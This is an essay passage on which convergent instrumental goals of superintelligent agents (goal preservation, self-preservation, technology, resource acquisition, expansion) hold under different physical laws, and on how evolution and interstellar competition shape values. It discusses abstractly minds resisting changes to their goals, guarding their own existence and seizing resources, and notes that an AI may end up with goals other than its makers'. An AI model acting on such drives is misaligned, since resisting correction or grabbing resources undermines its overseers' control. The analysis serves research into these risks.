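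*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a rule for dividing resources among uses. An agent should divide its computing so that the last unit given to each use adds the same amount to expected utility, since otherwise it could gain by moving some from one use to another. This "resource balance principle" also covers storage, sense organs and work on theorems. It holds wherever resources are limited and an agent can shift them between uses in small amounts. An agent with unlimited resources for every use would have nothing to balance.

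*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that an agent built to AIXI's design would compute forever and never act, because the design ignores limits of time and space. The paper contrasts AIXI with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, under which the best agent for a given machine runs the best program that machine can run.

The argument that agents will want to think better only partly fails in the abundance world. An agent there can examine every plan on any finite list immediately, so it doesn't need a faster algorithm. But it may still want information it can't compute, such as what another agent is about to do.

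Computers in the Life world use no energy, but they take time and space. Thinking is therefore useful up to a point, since a mind that works out where a stray pattern is heading must finish before the pattern arrives. In the indestructible world, every calculation permanently fills some space, so a mind has a reason to calculate no more than it needs to and to avoid working out the same thing twice. In the no-barrier world, agents can make any change they like, so knowing which one to make matters more.

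### Better technology and the alien pipes

Bostrom describes better technology as a more efficient way of turning inputs into things an agent values. An agent has reason to pursue it only if the benefits to that agent outweigh the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Mechanised looms produced cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

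Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to perfect whatever technologies would help it shape the world as it prefers. He also lists reasons it might not develop some of them, such as having no use for them or fearing that they would make rebellion easier if its own unity broke down.

Arbital's example of a machine with an unknown purpose is closer to the observer's problem. Explorers on a distant planet find a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables carrying high-voltage electricity. They don't know whether the builders wanted cars, computers or something else. But many goals require moving material from one place to another, and many require energy. The best layout for a pipe would probably stay the same for a long time, so it makes sense to use a hard material. The explorers can therefore conclude that someone designed the structure, even though they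 don't know its purpose.

This inference assumes that the builders needed to store or move something useful, and that metal and electricity were a good way to do it. The second assumption depends much more on physics and could be wrong even under our own physics. Arbital notes that nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way to transport energy, and argues more generally that narrow strategies are riskier predictions than broad ones. For example, many agents might want resources, but far fewer would mine them with pickaxes.

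The Life world has no metal or electricity. A mind there might still need to send signals between distant parts of its machinery, and could use a stream of gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. A clear lane for gliders would serve some of the same purposes as a cable, but a visitor looking for wires would miss it. She would also need to know what Life produces without a designer, since gliders often form by chance from random starting patterns.

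Even the broad claim depends on some assumptions about physics, because pipes and cables make sense only where useful things are unevenly spread and distance makes them hard to reach. In the no-barrier world, nobody needs to move things to use them. In the abundance world, matter and energy are available everywhere, though messages might still be worth sending.

Arbital defines convergence over utility functions written as programs of 20 to 1,000 bits, leaving out those that are too hard to compute or to plan with. A type of strategy is convergent if it seems to include the best findable strategy for at least 90 per cent of the remaining functions. People have to judge this using their beliefs about "our universe", so different types of strategy could be convergent for the same utility functions under other physical laws.

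Omohundro (2007) lists efficient methods that show how quickly a general goal can lead to engineering that depends on local physics. The list includes data compression, atomically precise structures, and reversible computation. Data compression should help any mind with limited storage, but the Life world has no atoms, and reversible computation saves no energy there. In the indestructible world, engineers would put much of their effort into testing designs by calculation before building them, because a failed prototype would stay in place forever.

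The strongest counterexample to better technology as a universal instrumental goal is the no-barrier world, where agents can make any physical change directly. They don't need tools to do this, though they may still look for better ways to choose which changes to make.

### Acquiring resources

Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as basic resources, and argues that having more of them would help with almost any goal. Arbital turns this into a sufficient condition. An agent will want every available joule if, for every plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This condition seems to hold for a mind that wants as many paperclips as possible, and also for one that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, since it can always use more energy to strengthen a fortress around the button.

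Even agents with modest goals might want more resources than they seem to need. Bostrom considers one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that it had counted correctly. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent and every check halves it. The first check removes half a percentage point of risk, and the tenth removes about a thousandth of a point. The agent keeps checking unless each check has some fixed downside, however small, in which case it eventually stops.

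Bostrom argues that impatience needn't stop expansion either. Suppose an agent values anything a century away half as much as the same thing now. Resources that a probe will reach in a thousand years then count for about a thousandth as much. But if the agent launches the probe shortly before that date, the resources used to launch it are discounted by about the same factor, so the expedition can still be worthwhile.

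The argument requires that something useful be scarce, that agents can gain control of it, and that having more of it still helps. Arbital notes an exception for agents that want only a limited task done with little effect on everything else. An agent's final goal might even be to use as few resources as possible.

The assumption that resources are scarce is false in the abundance world. The agent with 32 paperclips might go on checking them forever, using more and more computing, but it would take nothing from anyone. It would therefore be right to predict that the agent would use vast resources, but wrong to predict that it would seize them.

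In the Life world, no agent can collect energy, but clear space within reach is scarce. Influence from one cell can spread to at most (2t + 1)² cells in t steps, or about four million in a thousand steps. Although the grid is infinite, a mind with a deadline can use only a small part of it, so it has a reason to acquire that part.

Agents in the indestructible world can't break up a neighbour's machinery for parts and can only fill empty space, so they may have a strong reason to claim space but no reason to plunder. In the no-barrier world, a single agent has nothing to acquire because it can already rearrange everything. Several agents could easily take things from each other but may be unable to keep them.

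Bostrom himself warns that rivals of similar power complicate the argument even in our universe. A civilisation that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within its reach.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

A dispute about distant civilisations in our own universe suggests that knowing the physics wouldn't remove most of these difficulties. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that advanced aliens might be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season) until the universe cools, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

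The proposal starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, about 300 K, and 2.6 × 10^-23 joules at 2.7 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space today. A joule can therefore erase about 110 times as many bits at 2.7 K as at room temperature.

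A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that it would still have to erase bits to prepare fresh memory and correct errors. Each erasure uses energy, so a civilisation with a limited supply of energy can make only a limited number of them.

As the universe expands, its background radiation cools. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach its minimum temperature of about 2.67 × 10^-30 K in roughly 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. On these figures, the Earth's mass, converted to energy then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. A patient civilisation would therefore expand quickly to secure its supplies, then stay dormant until the universe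 had cooled.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that this argument assumes all the waste from erasure goes into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Any system with less entropy than it could have, given its energy, can absorb some, and the universe is full of such systems. Bennett and colleagues call the shortfall negentropy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background.

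Suppose a civilisation has two blocks, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. As heat flows from the hot block to the cold one, an engine can use the flow to clear memory and put the entropy into the colder block, until both are at 250 K. The entropy of the blocks has then risen by ln(250²/(400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin, which is enough to clear 4.7 × 10^22 bits. The calculation doesn't involve the temperature of outer space, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

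Waiting could help later, once everything the civilisation controls has reached one temperature. It can then run its engine only on the difference between its store of matter and the colder background. If R is the temperature of the store divided by that of the background, and C is the store's heat capacity, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (R − 1 − ln R)

Suppose the store is at 10 K and the background is at 5 K but will fall to 1 K. If a civilisation uses the temperature difference now, R is 2 and the expression in the second brackets is about 0.31. If it waits, R is 10 and the expression is about 6.7, so it gets nearly 22 times as many erasures. A civilisation that doesn't wait can't catch up by using each small drop in temperature as it comes. If it makes the steps half as large, it has twice as many but gets only a quarter as many erasures from each, so the total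 from them halves.

Bennett and colleagues argue that even this situation is far off. A civilisation could build a large container, trap some background radiation in it and use that as another store. It would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every internal difference in temperature or composition. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take over matter, including cold, inert matter.

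Bennett and colleagues' objection seems right about the universe today, where stars burn next to cold planets and a civilisation need not put its waste into the background radiation. They are less sure about the far future, because their model leaves out the thinning of that radiation and the limits of insulation. They say it is unclear whether waiting would still help in a more realistic model. Sandberg and colleagues also say one of their own assumptions might fail. If a civilisation could turn energy into something it valued without computing, the energy needed to erase information might not matter to it.

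Both papers start from the same physical laws and the same forecast of a colder universe, and both predict that civilisations will gather resources. They disagree about whether to use those resources now or wait more than a trillion years, because they differ on where a computer can put its entropy. An observer who knew every law of another universe could make a similar mistake by overlooking a question like this one.

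She also couldn't assume anything like Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat proportional to the temperature. In our physics, the exact microscopic state of an isolated system preserves information about its past, so clearing a memory means moving that information elsewhere. In the Life world, a lone live cell vanishes without heating anything, so there would be no reason to wait for lower temperatures before erasing a bit. In the indestructible world, erasing a bit would be impossible.

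### From the least to the most dependent on physics

The test worlds affect the five goals differently. Some of the failures in the table are only partial.

| Goal | What the world must provide | A world where it holds | A world where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's goals | goals that can change and affect later actions; some way to protect them | indestructible world, for each new part of a mind | no-barrier world, if no defence works |
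| Better thinking | choices that further computing or information would improve at an acceptable cost | Life world | abundance world, for computing but not for all information |
| Self-preservation | agents that can be destroyed and whose survival changes outcomes | Life world | indestructible world, if the mind has room to grow |
| Better technology | methods that differ in what they achieve and repay the cost of finding them | indestructible world | no-barrier world, for tools that extend reach |
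| Acquiring resources | useful things that are scarce, obtainable and still helpful in larger amounts | Life world | abundance world |

Of these instrumental goals, keeping one's goals depends least on physics. A mind's reason to keep its goals comes almost entirely from the relation between what it wants now and what it will do later, which can exist without energy, distance or wear. Physical laws mainly determine which threats the mind faces and how it can respond. The social exceptions require other agents, but these could exist under many kinds of physical law.

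The next instrumental goal is better thinking. Some further information could help any mind that is uncertain and has a choice to make. But how much calculation is worthwhile depends on the resources computing requires, and an observer who knows only that a mind is superintelligent can't tell whether it has already done enough.

Self-preservation depends on physics more than goal-keeping does, but less than some other instrumental goals. Like goal-keeping, it requires a future worth influencing, but it also requires the agent to have a particular body or program that others can destroy and that nothing else can easily replace. Whether an agent tries to preserve itself also depends on how it values its own death, which would remain uncertain even if we knew the physics.

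Technology depends more heavily on physics, because which methods are better depends on what the laws allow. The observer might reasonably expect many minds to look for better methods wherever these exist, but she couldn't say whether they would build pipes, glider lanes or nothing she would recognise as a machine.

Of the five instrumental goals, resource acquisition depends most on physics. A mind has reason to acquire resources only if they are scarce, it can gain control of them, and having more of them is useful. Any one of these conditions can be false while the other two are true. Even when all three are true, physical laws determine whether a mind gets more by taking resources from others, by filling empty space or by waiting.

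## What natural selection predicts in any physics

Convergent instrumental goals don't determine what a mind wants for its own sake. Animals on Earth get their final goals largely from natural selection, which makes traits more common when the animals that have them leave more descendants. If most minds in other universes also have evolved ancestors, the observer might use evolutionary theory to predict something about their values without knowing what those ancestors were made of.

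### Minds with evolved ancestors

According to Oesterheld, almost all inhabitants of the multiverse either evolved or descend from agents that did. He counts artificial minds as descendants of the creatures that built them. The main exceptions he mentions are Boltzmann brains, which are minds assembled by random fluctuations of matter, and he thinks these have no significant impact. He bases the claim on "conventional views of the multiverse and its physical laws", so it doesn't cover every possible physics.

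The claim is plausible because selection is the only known process that produces complicated, working things without a designer, and a designer is itself a complicated, working thing. Chance could also produce a mind, but much less often. In an infinite Life world whose cells start out live or dead at random, a particular pattern of k cells appears at a given place with probability 2^-k. If the smallest thinking pattern takes up a million cells, and the smallest pattern that can copy itself and evolve takes up 100,000, then counting one pattern of each kind, there are 2^900,000 replicators for every mind formed by chance. Even if only one in 10^1000 of these replicators had descendants that think, evolved minds would be far more common.

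This calculation assumes that replicators are much simpler than minds and that the world starts out random. Some universes might begin with a finished mind, or have laws under which minds are as basic as particles are in ours. Evolution would not be needed to explain the minds in those universes. How much such universes matter depends on the measure, and a simplicity weighting could favour them if some minds have short descriptions.

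Even in our universe, it is unclear how much had to arise by chance before selection could begin. In *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, Koonin argues that selection inevitably takes over once an efficient enough mechanism for copying and translating genes has arisen by chance. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer asked what guarantees this.

Knowing the values of an evolved species may also be little help in predicting those of a superintelligence descended from it. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create artificial superintelligence, because evolution doesn't make minds that are easy to maintain or improve. He adds that programming an AI to pursue its makers' goals might be difficult, so it could have different ones. Evolutionary theory might then correctly predict the makers' values but be wrong about the superintelligence's.

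### Selection without chemistry

Selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. The members could be animals, programs or patterns on a grid, and "offspring" can mean anything that inherits its traits from them.

The geneticist George Price published a general equation for this in 1970:

ΔZ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / W

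Here z is an individual's value for some trait, w is its number of offspring, and d is the average difference between its offspring's values and its own. Z and W are the population averages of z and w, ΔZ is the change in Z over one generation, and E denotes the average over all parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus W × Z. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

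Suppose half the members of a population have a trait (z = 1) and leave two offspring each, while the other half lack it (z = 0) and leave one each. The average of w × z is 1, and W × Z is 3/2 × 1/2, or 3/4, so the covariance is 1/4. If offspring always resemble their parents, d is zero, and the trait's share rises by 1/4 divided by 3/2, or 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. If instead a quarter of the bearers' offspring lose the trait, E(w × d) is −1/4, which cancels the covariance, and the trait's share stays at 1/2.

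Inheritance therefore has to be fairly accurate. Consider a replicator with 100 parts that makes two copies of itself and then breaks down. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of being copied wrongly, about 37 per cent of copies are perfect, so the replicator leaves only 0.73 perfect copies on average and its design dies out. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error it leaves 1.81, and the design spreads. But selection also requires differences between replicators, so either copying must sometimes go wrong or something else must introduce them.

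None of this requires energy, death or scarcity. In the abundance world, every lineage could grow without running out of anything, but faster-growing lineages would still make up a growing share of the population. In the indestructible world, no variant disappears, but its share can shrink towards zero. The case for selection is weakest in the no-barrier world, where any agent can rewrite any other and offspring may not resemble their parents for long.

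The Price equation is true in all these worlds because it is a mathematical identity. To predict which traits will spread, the observer also has to know which ones lead to more offspring, and that usually depends on the surroundings. Even then, she can predict behaviour better than desires. A parent that feeds its young because it loves them and a parent that feeds them because it can't stand the crying may leave the same number of descendants, but a superintelligence that inherited the first motive would want something quite different from one that inherited the second.

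### When evolution favours caution

Some of the most precise predictions about evolved preferences concern risk. Suppose a gambling type multiplies by 3 in a good generation and by 0.3 in a bad one, with equal probability, while a steady type always multiplies by 1.1. Gamblers have more offspring on average, 1.65 compared with 1.1.

If each gambler's luck is independent of the others', good and bad luck even out in a large population, and the gamblers multiply by about 1.65 every generation. After ten generations their number has grown about 150-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for the steady types.

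If all gamblers have good or bad luck together, their population multiplies by 3 in some generations and by 0.3 in others. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 0.9, so its typical growth factor per generation is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. The gamblers usually dwindle while the steady type grows. They still have a 38 per cent chance of having grown more than the steady type after ten generations, but this falls to about 10 per cent after a hundred and then approaches zero.

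A little independence reverses this result. Suppose the gamblers live in two valleys whose luck is independent, and their offspring spread evenly over both in every generation. Both valleys do well a quarter of the time, both do badly a quarter of the time, and otherwise the population multiplies by 1.65. The typical growth factor is now about 1.25, which is higher than the steady type's. Whether evolution favours caution in this example therefore depends on how far a single event's effects can reach and how far offspring can travel. Influence in the Life world travels slowly enough for distant regions to have separate luck, whereas a single agent in the no-barrier world could ruin every lineage at once.

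Evolution generally favours more aversion to shared risks than to independent ones, but the kind of shared risk also matters. *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) identifies conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages makes a population grow faster than its average fertility would suggest, while the same risk at old ages makes it grow more slowly. In the model in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, the evolutionarily best behaviour follows a utility function with separate terms for environmental changes that alter birth and death rates and for disasters that suddenly reduce the population. To predict a species' attitudes to risk, an observer who knew that its ancestors had faced shared risks would still need to know whom those risks affected, and how.

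### When evolution favours impatience

Evolution can also affect how much a creature values the future. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) showed that if all risks to survival and reproduction are independent across individuals, selection favours discounting the future at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. If a population grows by 2 per cent a year and 3 per cent of adults die each year, a child born next year would count about 5 per cent less than one born now. The later child would be a smaller share of a larger population, and the parent might die before having it.

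Shared risks to survival push the evolved discount rate above this sum. In an extreme example from *Impatience and aggregate risk*, a population doubles every year unless a shared risk strikes. Selection favours creatures suited to the scenario in which the risk never strikes, where waiting a year to have a child halves that child's share of the population. The essay adds that our ancestors faced many shared risks, such as drought and crop failure, so humans could have evolved to be impatient even though their numbers hardly grew.

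A different world could produce much more patient creatures. Nothing dies in the indestructible world, so population growth would be the only reason left to discount the future, and growth might slow as empty space filled up. Our own impatience also has a particular history. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) argues that hunting and gathering refined human attitudes to time and risk.

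Oesterheld suggests another feature that many evolved minds might share. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about near things concretely and distant things abstractly, and this affects what they value. For example, someone might support legalising cannabis but be uncomfortable if their daughter smoked it regularly. Oesterheld expects the same split in many other intelligent species, because every animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, while making tools and farming also require thinking about the distant future. This seems reasonable where distance and delay matter. In the no-barrier world nothing is far away in space, though the future could still be distant.

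### Life among random programs

No one has observed life beginning in another universe, but researchers can build small artificial universes. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. In their main programming language, ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, and two of those commands copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. The researchers did not reward programs for copying or for anything else.

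Even so, self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutations. In a version of another language, Forth, that allows a replicator just one byte long, they took over in nearly all runs within 1,000 rounds.

In a third language, SUBLEQ, no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, but it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. When the researchers inserted a replicator by hand, its copies often took over. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and a particular string of 25 bytes turns up by chance only about once in 10^60 tries. So even if the observer knew that a universe could support computers, she couldn't tell how easily life would start there.

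Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Later work partly contradicts this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds replicators before they spread. Interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million tests on average. Choosing every byte at random took about 29 million tests, but making half the bytes commands reduced this to 450,000 without any interaction. A replicator still needed interaction to take over.

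Selection can lead to more than copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, an artificial world that Ray started with a replicator he had written. As the replicator's mutated descendants competed for processor time and memory, some became parasites and others formed partnerships.

These experiments make it more believable that selection can start under unfamiliar laws, although the main language had built-in commands for copying, which another universe might lack. They provide no evidence about how often replicators lead to minds. The programs also have no preferences to study, and the fact that they copy themselves doesn't mean they want copies.

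### Convergence among competing programs

If separate lines of evolution tend towards the same result, the observer wouldn't need to know their histories to predict it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports some convergence in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, an algorithm used a language model to write and modify warriors, searching for a new one that did well against the champions of earlier rounds.

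Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 warriors written by humans. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, but their code remained as varied. They compare this to eyes, which insects and mammals evolved separately. But the effect was weak. It was visible only in the combined statistics, and according to their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

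All 96 runs also used the same memory rules, scoring rule and language model, which may have favoured certain designs. The results therefore show that different starting points can lead to similar behaviour within one small world, but they don't show that different worlds would produce it. The runs converged on a way of surviving and eliminating opponents, which is closer to an instrumental strategy than to a final goal.

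The setup may even have made the competition more orderly than natural evolution, because new warriors also faced earlier champions, while extinct species don't usually come back to compete. When new warriors faced only the latest champion, the researchers found many circles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Keeping up to ten earlier champions as opponents reduced the number of circles by 77 per cent.

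### How much of the shaping physics does

Biologists can predict some features of complex organisms from selection alone. Selection favours parts that copy themselves, even at the expense of other parts. A body with specialised organs can therefore evolve only if something removes most of the conflict between its parts. In animals, this happens largely because each body grows from one cell, so a liver cell has the same genes as the sperm or egg cells and can pass them on by helping those cells. A complex alien should likewise consist of smaller units that once reproduced separately. At each level of organisation, something should align the units' interests, probably a stage at which each new generation starts from very few units.

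This prediction doesn't require carbon, and a version of it could apply to patterns in the Life world. But the observer can use it to infer only how an organism's parts fit together, not what the whole organism wants. It also assumes that complicated bodies can't evolve from a single replicator in some other way, and that assumption may not hold under unfamiliar laws.

*The laws of life* (Cockell, 2017) gives physics a larger role. Cockell argues that different animals have similar wings because aerodynamics allows few good designs, and that "convergent evolution" is often just biologists' term for convergence through physical laws. Wheels are rare in nature partly because they can't get over obstacles higher than their radius. A chain of 200 amino acids could form about 10^260 different proteins, but the parts of proteins fold into only a few basic shapes, possibly because these are the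 most stable. He also expects alien life to use carbon, because quantum physics lets carbon form an unusual variety of molecules. In a book passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Cockell suggests that life elsewhere "might be remarkably similar to life on Earth".

Cockell agrees that selection and physics work together but leaves open how tightly physics restricts the outcome. If he is right about the influence of physics, aliens in our universe become easier to predict, and aliens in universes with different physics become harder to predict. Eyes have evolved dozens of times on Earth, but always under the same light. Similar solutions on one planet are therefore weak evidence about what selection would produce under other physical laws. The same is true of desires that evolved to suit similar bodies and dangers.

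### The consciences of bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined humans who grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would object. He still expected these humans to have a conscience, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts and enough intelligence would develop a sense of right and wrong.

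If Darwin was right, the observer might expect natural selection to give an intelligent social species norms, but she couldn't work out what they were without knowing how the species lived. Killing a sibling could be a duty in one species and the worst crime in another. In the indestructible world nobody could kill a sibling, so there would be no such duty, although there might be a duty to wall siblings in and stop them from growing.

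Even the prediction that there will be norms assumes a social species whose members can disobey and think about what they have done. A lone mind that spread over a whole planet might never have needed norms. Oesterheld warns against just-so stories, plausible tales about why some human practice had to evolve everywhere. To avoid them, he suggests starting with human values and checking whether evolution systematically favours them or whether they are accidents of our history.

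### Whether reciprocity is common

Reciprocity (returning help for help and harm for harm) seems a good candidate for a value that evolution produces widely. It doesn't depend on any particular food or body, and building a civilisation seems to require cooperation. One might conclude that most superintelligences descend from creatures that valued fairness between partners.

A simple model shows when reciprocity can evolve. Two creatures meet repeatedly, and in each round either can give up 1 unit of reproductive success to give the other 3. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another. Defectors never help. Reciprocators help in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move, a strategy known as tit for tat. When two reciprocators meet, each gains 2 units per round over an average of ten rounds, for an average total of 20. When a defector meets a reciprocator, the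 defector gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, while the reciprocator loses 1, and when two defectors meet, neither gets anything.

With random pairing, reciprocators do better than defectors if they make up more than 1/18 of the population, or about 6 per cent. Below that they die out, so the same laws can produce a population of either reciprocators or defectors, depending on the starting share of each. If the chance of another round is only 40 per cent, reciprocators need to make up more than three quarters of the population. If partners never meet again, defectors always do better. In general, reciprocators can do at least as well as defectors only if the chance of another round is at least the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain, which is 1/3 here.

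The model also assumes that creatures remember how a partner behaved and can withhold help. Permanent records would make remembering easier in the indestructible world. In the abundance world, partners would have to trade something other than matter or energy, such as information. In the no-barrier world, a partner could take what a reciprocator refused to give, or erase the reciprocator's memory of being cheated. In the Life world, a partner's first hostile act might destroy the reciprocator and leave nobody to retaliate.

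Cooperation doesn't always need reciprocity either. Genetically identical creatures can evolve to help each other whenever the total benefit exceeds the helper's loss, even if nobody returns the favour. A civilisation of clones could therefore build a superintelligence without having any concept of fair exchange. The observer can conclude only that reciprocity is likely among unrelated creatures that meet often, remember each other and can refuse to help.

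The superintelligent descendants of evolved creatures may or may not still value reciprocity. Evolved creatures may feel gratitude and resentment even when these feelings serve no other goal, and might pass them on to the minds they build. But a mind could also return favours only as a means to other goals, and stop once it no longer needed partners.

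## Competition between civilisations and the values their successors keep

Selection may continue after a species builds a superintelligence. If civilisations spread through space, the faster ones end up with more of it, and their values shape more of the universe. Buhler, who doubted that moral truth would have much effect on the future, expected competition to favour values that help a civilisation expand. The full argument is called the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, where "grabby" means inclined to take territory. It has three premises, the last of which often goes unstated.

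1. Agents with some values expand faster or further than agents with others.
2. Agents that expand more end up controlling more territory and resources.
3. Colonies and successors mostly keep the values of whoever sent them out.

If all three conditions hold, values that favour expansion will be over-represented among the civilisations that control the most. An observer would miss this effect if she counted each civilisation once instead of weighting it by how much it controls.

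The selection can happen between civilisations or among the colonies of a single one. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models selection among colonies. Colonists send "seeds" to oases such as stars, where each seed grows a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land at one gets it. If a colony launches N seeds and has to launch A for one to survive the journey, it leaves N/A successors on average. At the edge of the settled region, this ratio has to fall to 1. If colonies there averaged more than one successor, some of their descendants would give up a little growth for more speed and form a new edge farther out. The winning strategy is therefore to spread as fast as possible while keeping N/A at 1 or more.

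Small differences matter only after many rounds. Suppose one lineage moves ten light-years every 100 years, and another takes 101 years because it spends an extra year at each stop on something it enjoys. After ten stops the second lineage is a tenth of a stop behind, but after a thousand it is about ten stops behind, and others have taken the oases ahead of it. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model involves short hops and therefore many generations. If probes can cross enormous distances in one journey, there are few generations, and competition may lead to different strategies.

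Hanson (2003) wrote in a mailing-list message that, unless someone has unified control over the universe, the only natural preferences are those that result in the most progeny. This goes beyond what his model supports, because the model predicts how colonists at the edge behave, and colonists with different desires could behave the same way.

### The price of caring about side effects

Concern about suffering is the standard example of a value that slows expansion. Two civilisations might both want happy lives, while only one minds suffering. The fastest way to expand produces 10 units of happiness and, as a side effect, 2 units of suffering. A more careful way produces no suffering but secures 1 per cent less territory, and so only 9.9 units of happiness. The civilisation that is indifferent to suffering prefers the fast way because it produces more happiness. If the other gives happiness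 and suffering equal weight, it values the fast way at only 8 units and so prefers the careful way. It therefore expands a little more slowly, although it wants happy lives just as much.

The same reasoning applies to any value that expansion would violate, such as the belief that it is wrong to disturb empty planets, or the wish to keep a civilisation's members close to home. On this argument, the largest civilisations would have few such values, whatever else they cared about.

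### Expanding first and choosing later

The main objection is that a patient agent can expand as fast as anyone and turn to its final goal once nothing is left to claim. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the universe with good lives, and a rival wants only to spread. Both send out self-copying probes, which need engines, factories, navigation data and technical knowledge. An instruction to start creating good lives later might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation's would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Dust and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

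If this is right, selection acts on strategy and has almost no effect on final goals. Expansion would be another convergent instrumental goal, so the observer could predict, without knowing a superintelligence's final goals, that it would spread.

Hanson's later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), supports part of this objection. He argues that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a few colonists behind for good. Those colonists develop their oasis, repopulate abandoned ones nearby and fight off later invaders. Competition at the edge of colonisation selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, so Hanson expects the behaviour of those who stay to be "somewhat arbitrary". His claim about progeny may therefore be roughly right at the edge but wrong far behind it, where most settled territory lies.

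Not every agent can use the patient strategy. An agent that wants results within a century has no reason to wait a billion years. One that hates suffering has to prevent the suffering that expansion itself causes, for instance in the minds that run its probes, while it expands. It also has to prepare for conflict with other civilisations before it meets them, and to guard against a fault or an enemy making its machinery cause suffering. An agent that objects to taking any territory would reject the strategy because it involves doing so.

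Competition therefore does select against some final goals, mainly those that forbid the means of expanding or count them as a loss. The strength of this selection depends partly on how fast civilisations can travel. If even a mildly expansionist civilisation can get close to the speed of light, a fanatical one can expand only slightly faster. A cautious civilisation might also be able to end the competition. In some theories, empty space is only temporarily stable, and a powerful enough agent could trigger a collapse that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. An agent that cared only about preventing suffering might choose to do this, and its rivals could not protect themselves by expanding. Nobody knows whether such a collapse is possible in our universe, and it may be impossible in others.

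### Who gets to found a civilisation

A series of competitions may also determine who shapes a civilisation before it starts expanding into space. Some kinds of chemistry produce life sooner than others, and some planets suit complex life better. One species comes to dominate its planet, then some regions, states and companies gain a lead, and finally a few individuals have the most influence over the first superintelligences. On Earth these might be ten people or ten thousand. If similar contestants tend to win everywhere, these founders could resemble one another more than their biology would suggest. For example, they might usually be technically skilled, ambitious and able to cooperate in large teams.

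*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces a 2025 series on these filters, considers the hypothesis that a human civilisation in space would create about as much value per unit of resources as others. One reason it gives is that strong selection may leave few kinds of founder. Another is that we may know too little about how founders affect the far future to expect any difference. Only the first reason is evidence that values are alike, because under the second, civilisations' values could differ greatly without our being able to predict which would create more value.

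Some filters might favour civilisations that do not expand. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive its limits, leaving a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons before settling much of the galaxy.

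Even if these filters work as described, they may not determine which civilisations hold the most territory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 aggressive and 100 peaceful civilisations develop dangerous weapons. One aggressive civilisation survives and settles 1,000 stars, while 50 peaceful ones survive and settle ten each. Peaceful civilisations then outnumber aggressive ones by 50 to 1 but hold only a third of the settled stars. Sagan and Newman's filter would have to remove nearly every aggressive civilisation for peaceful ones to hold most settled stars.

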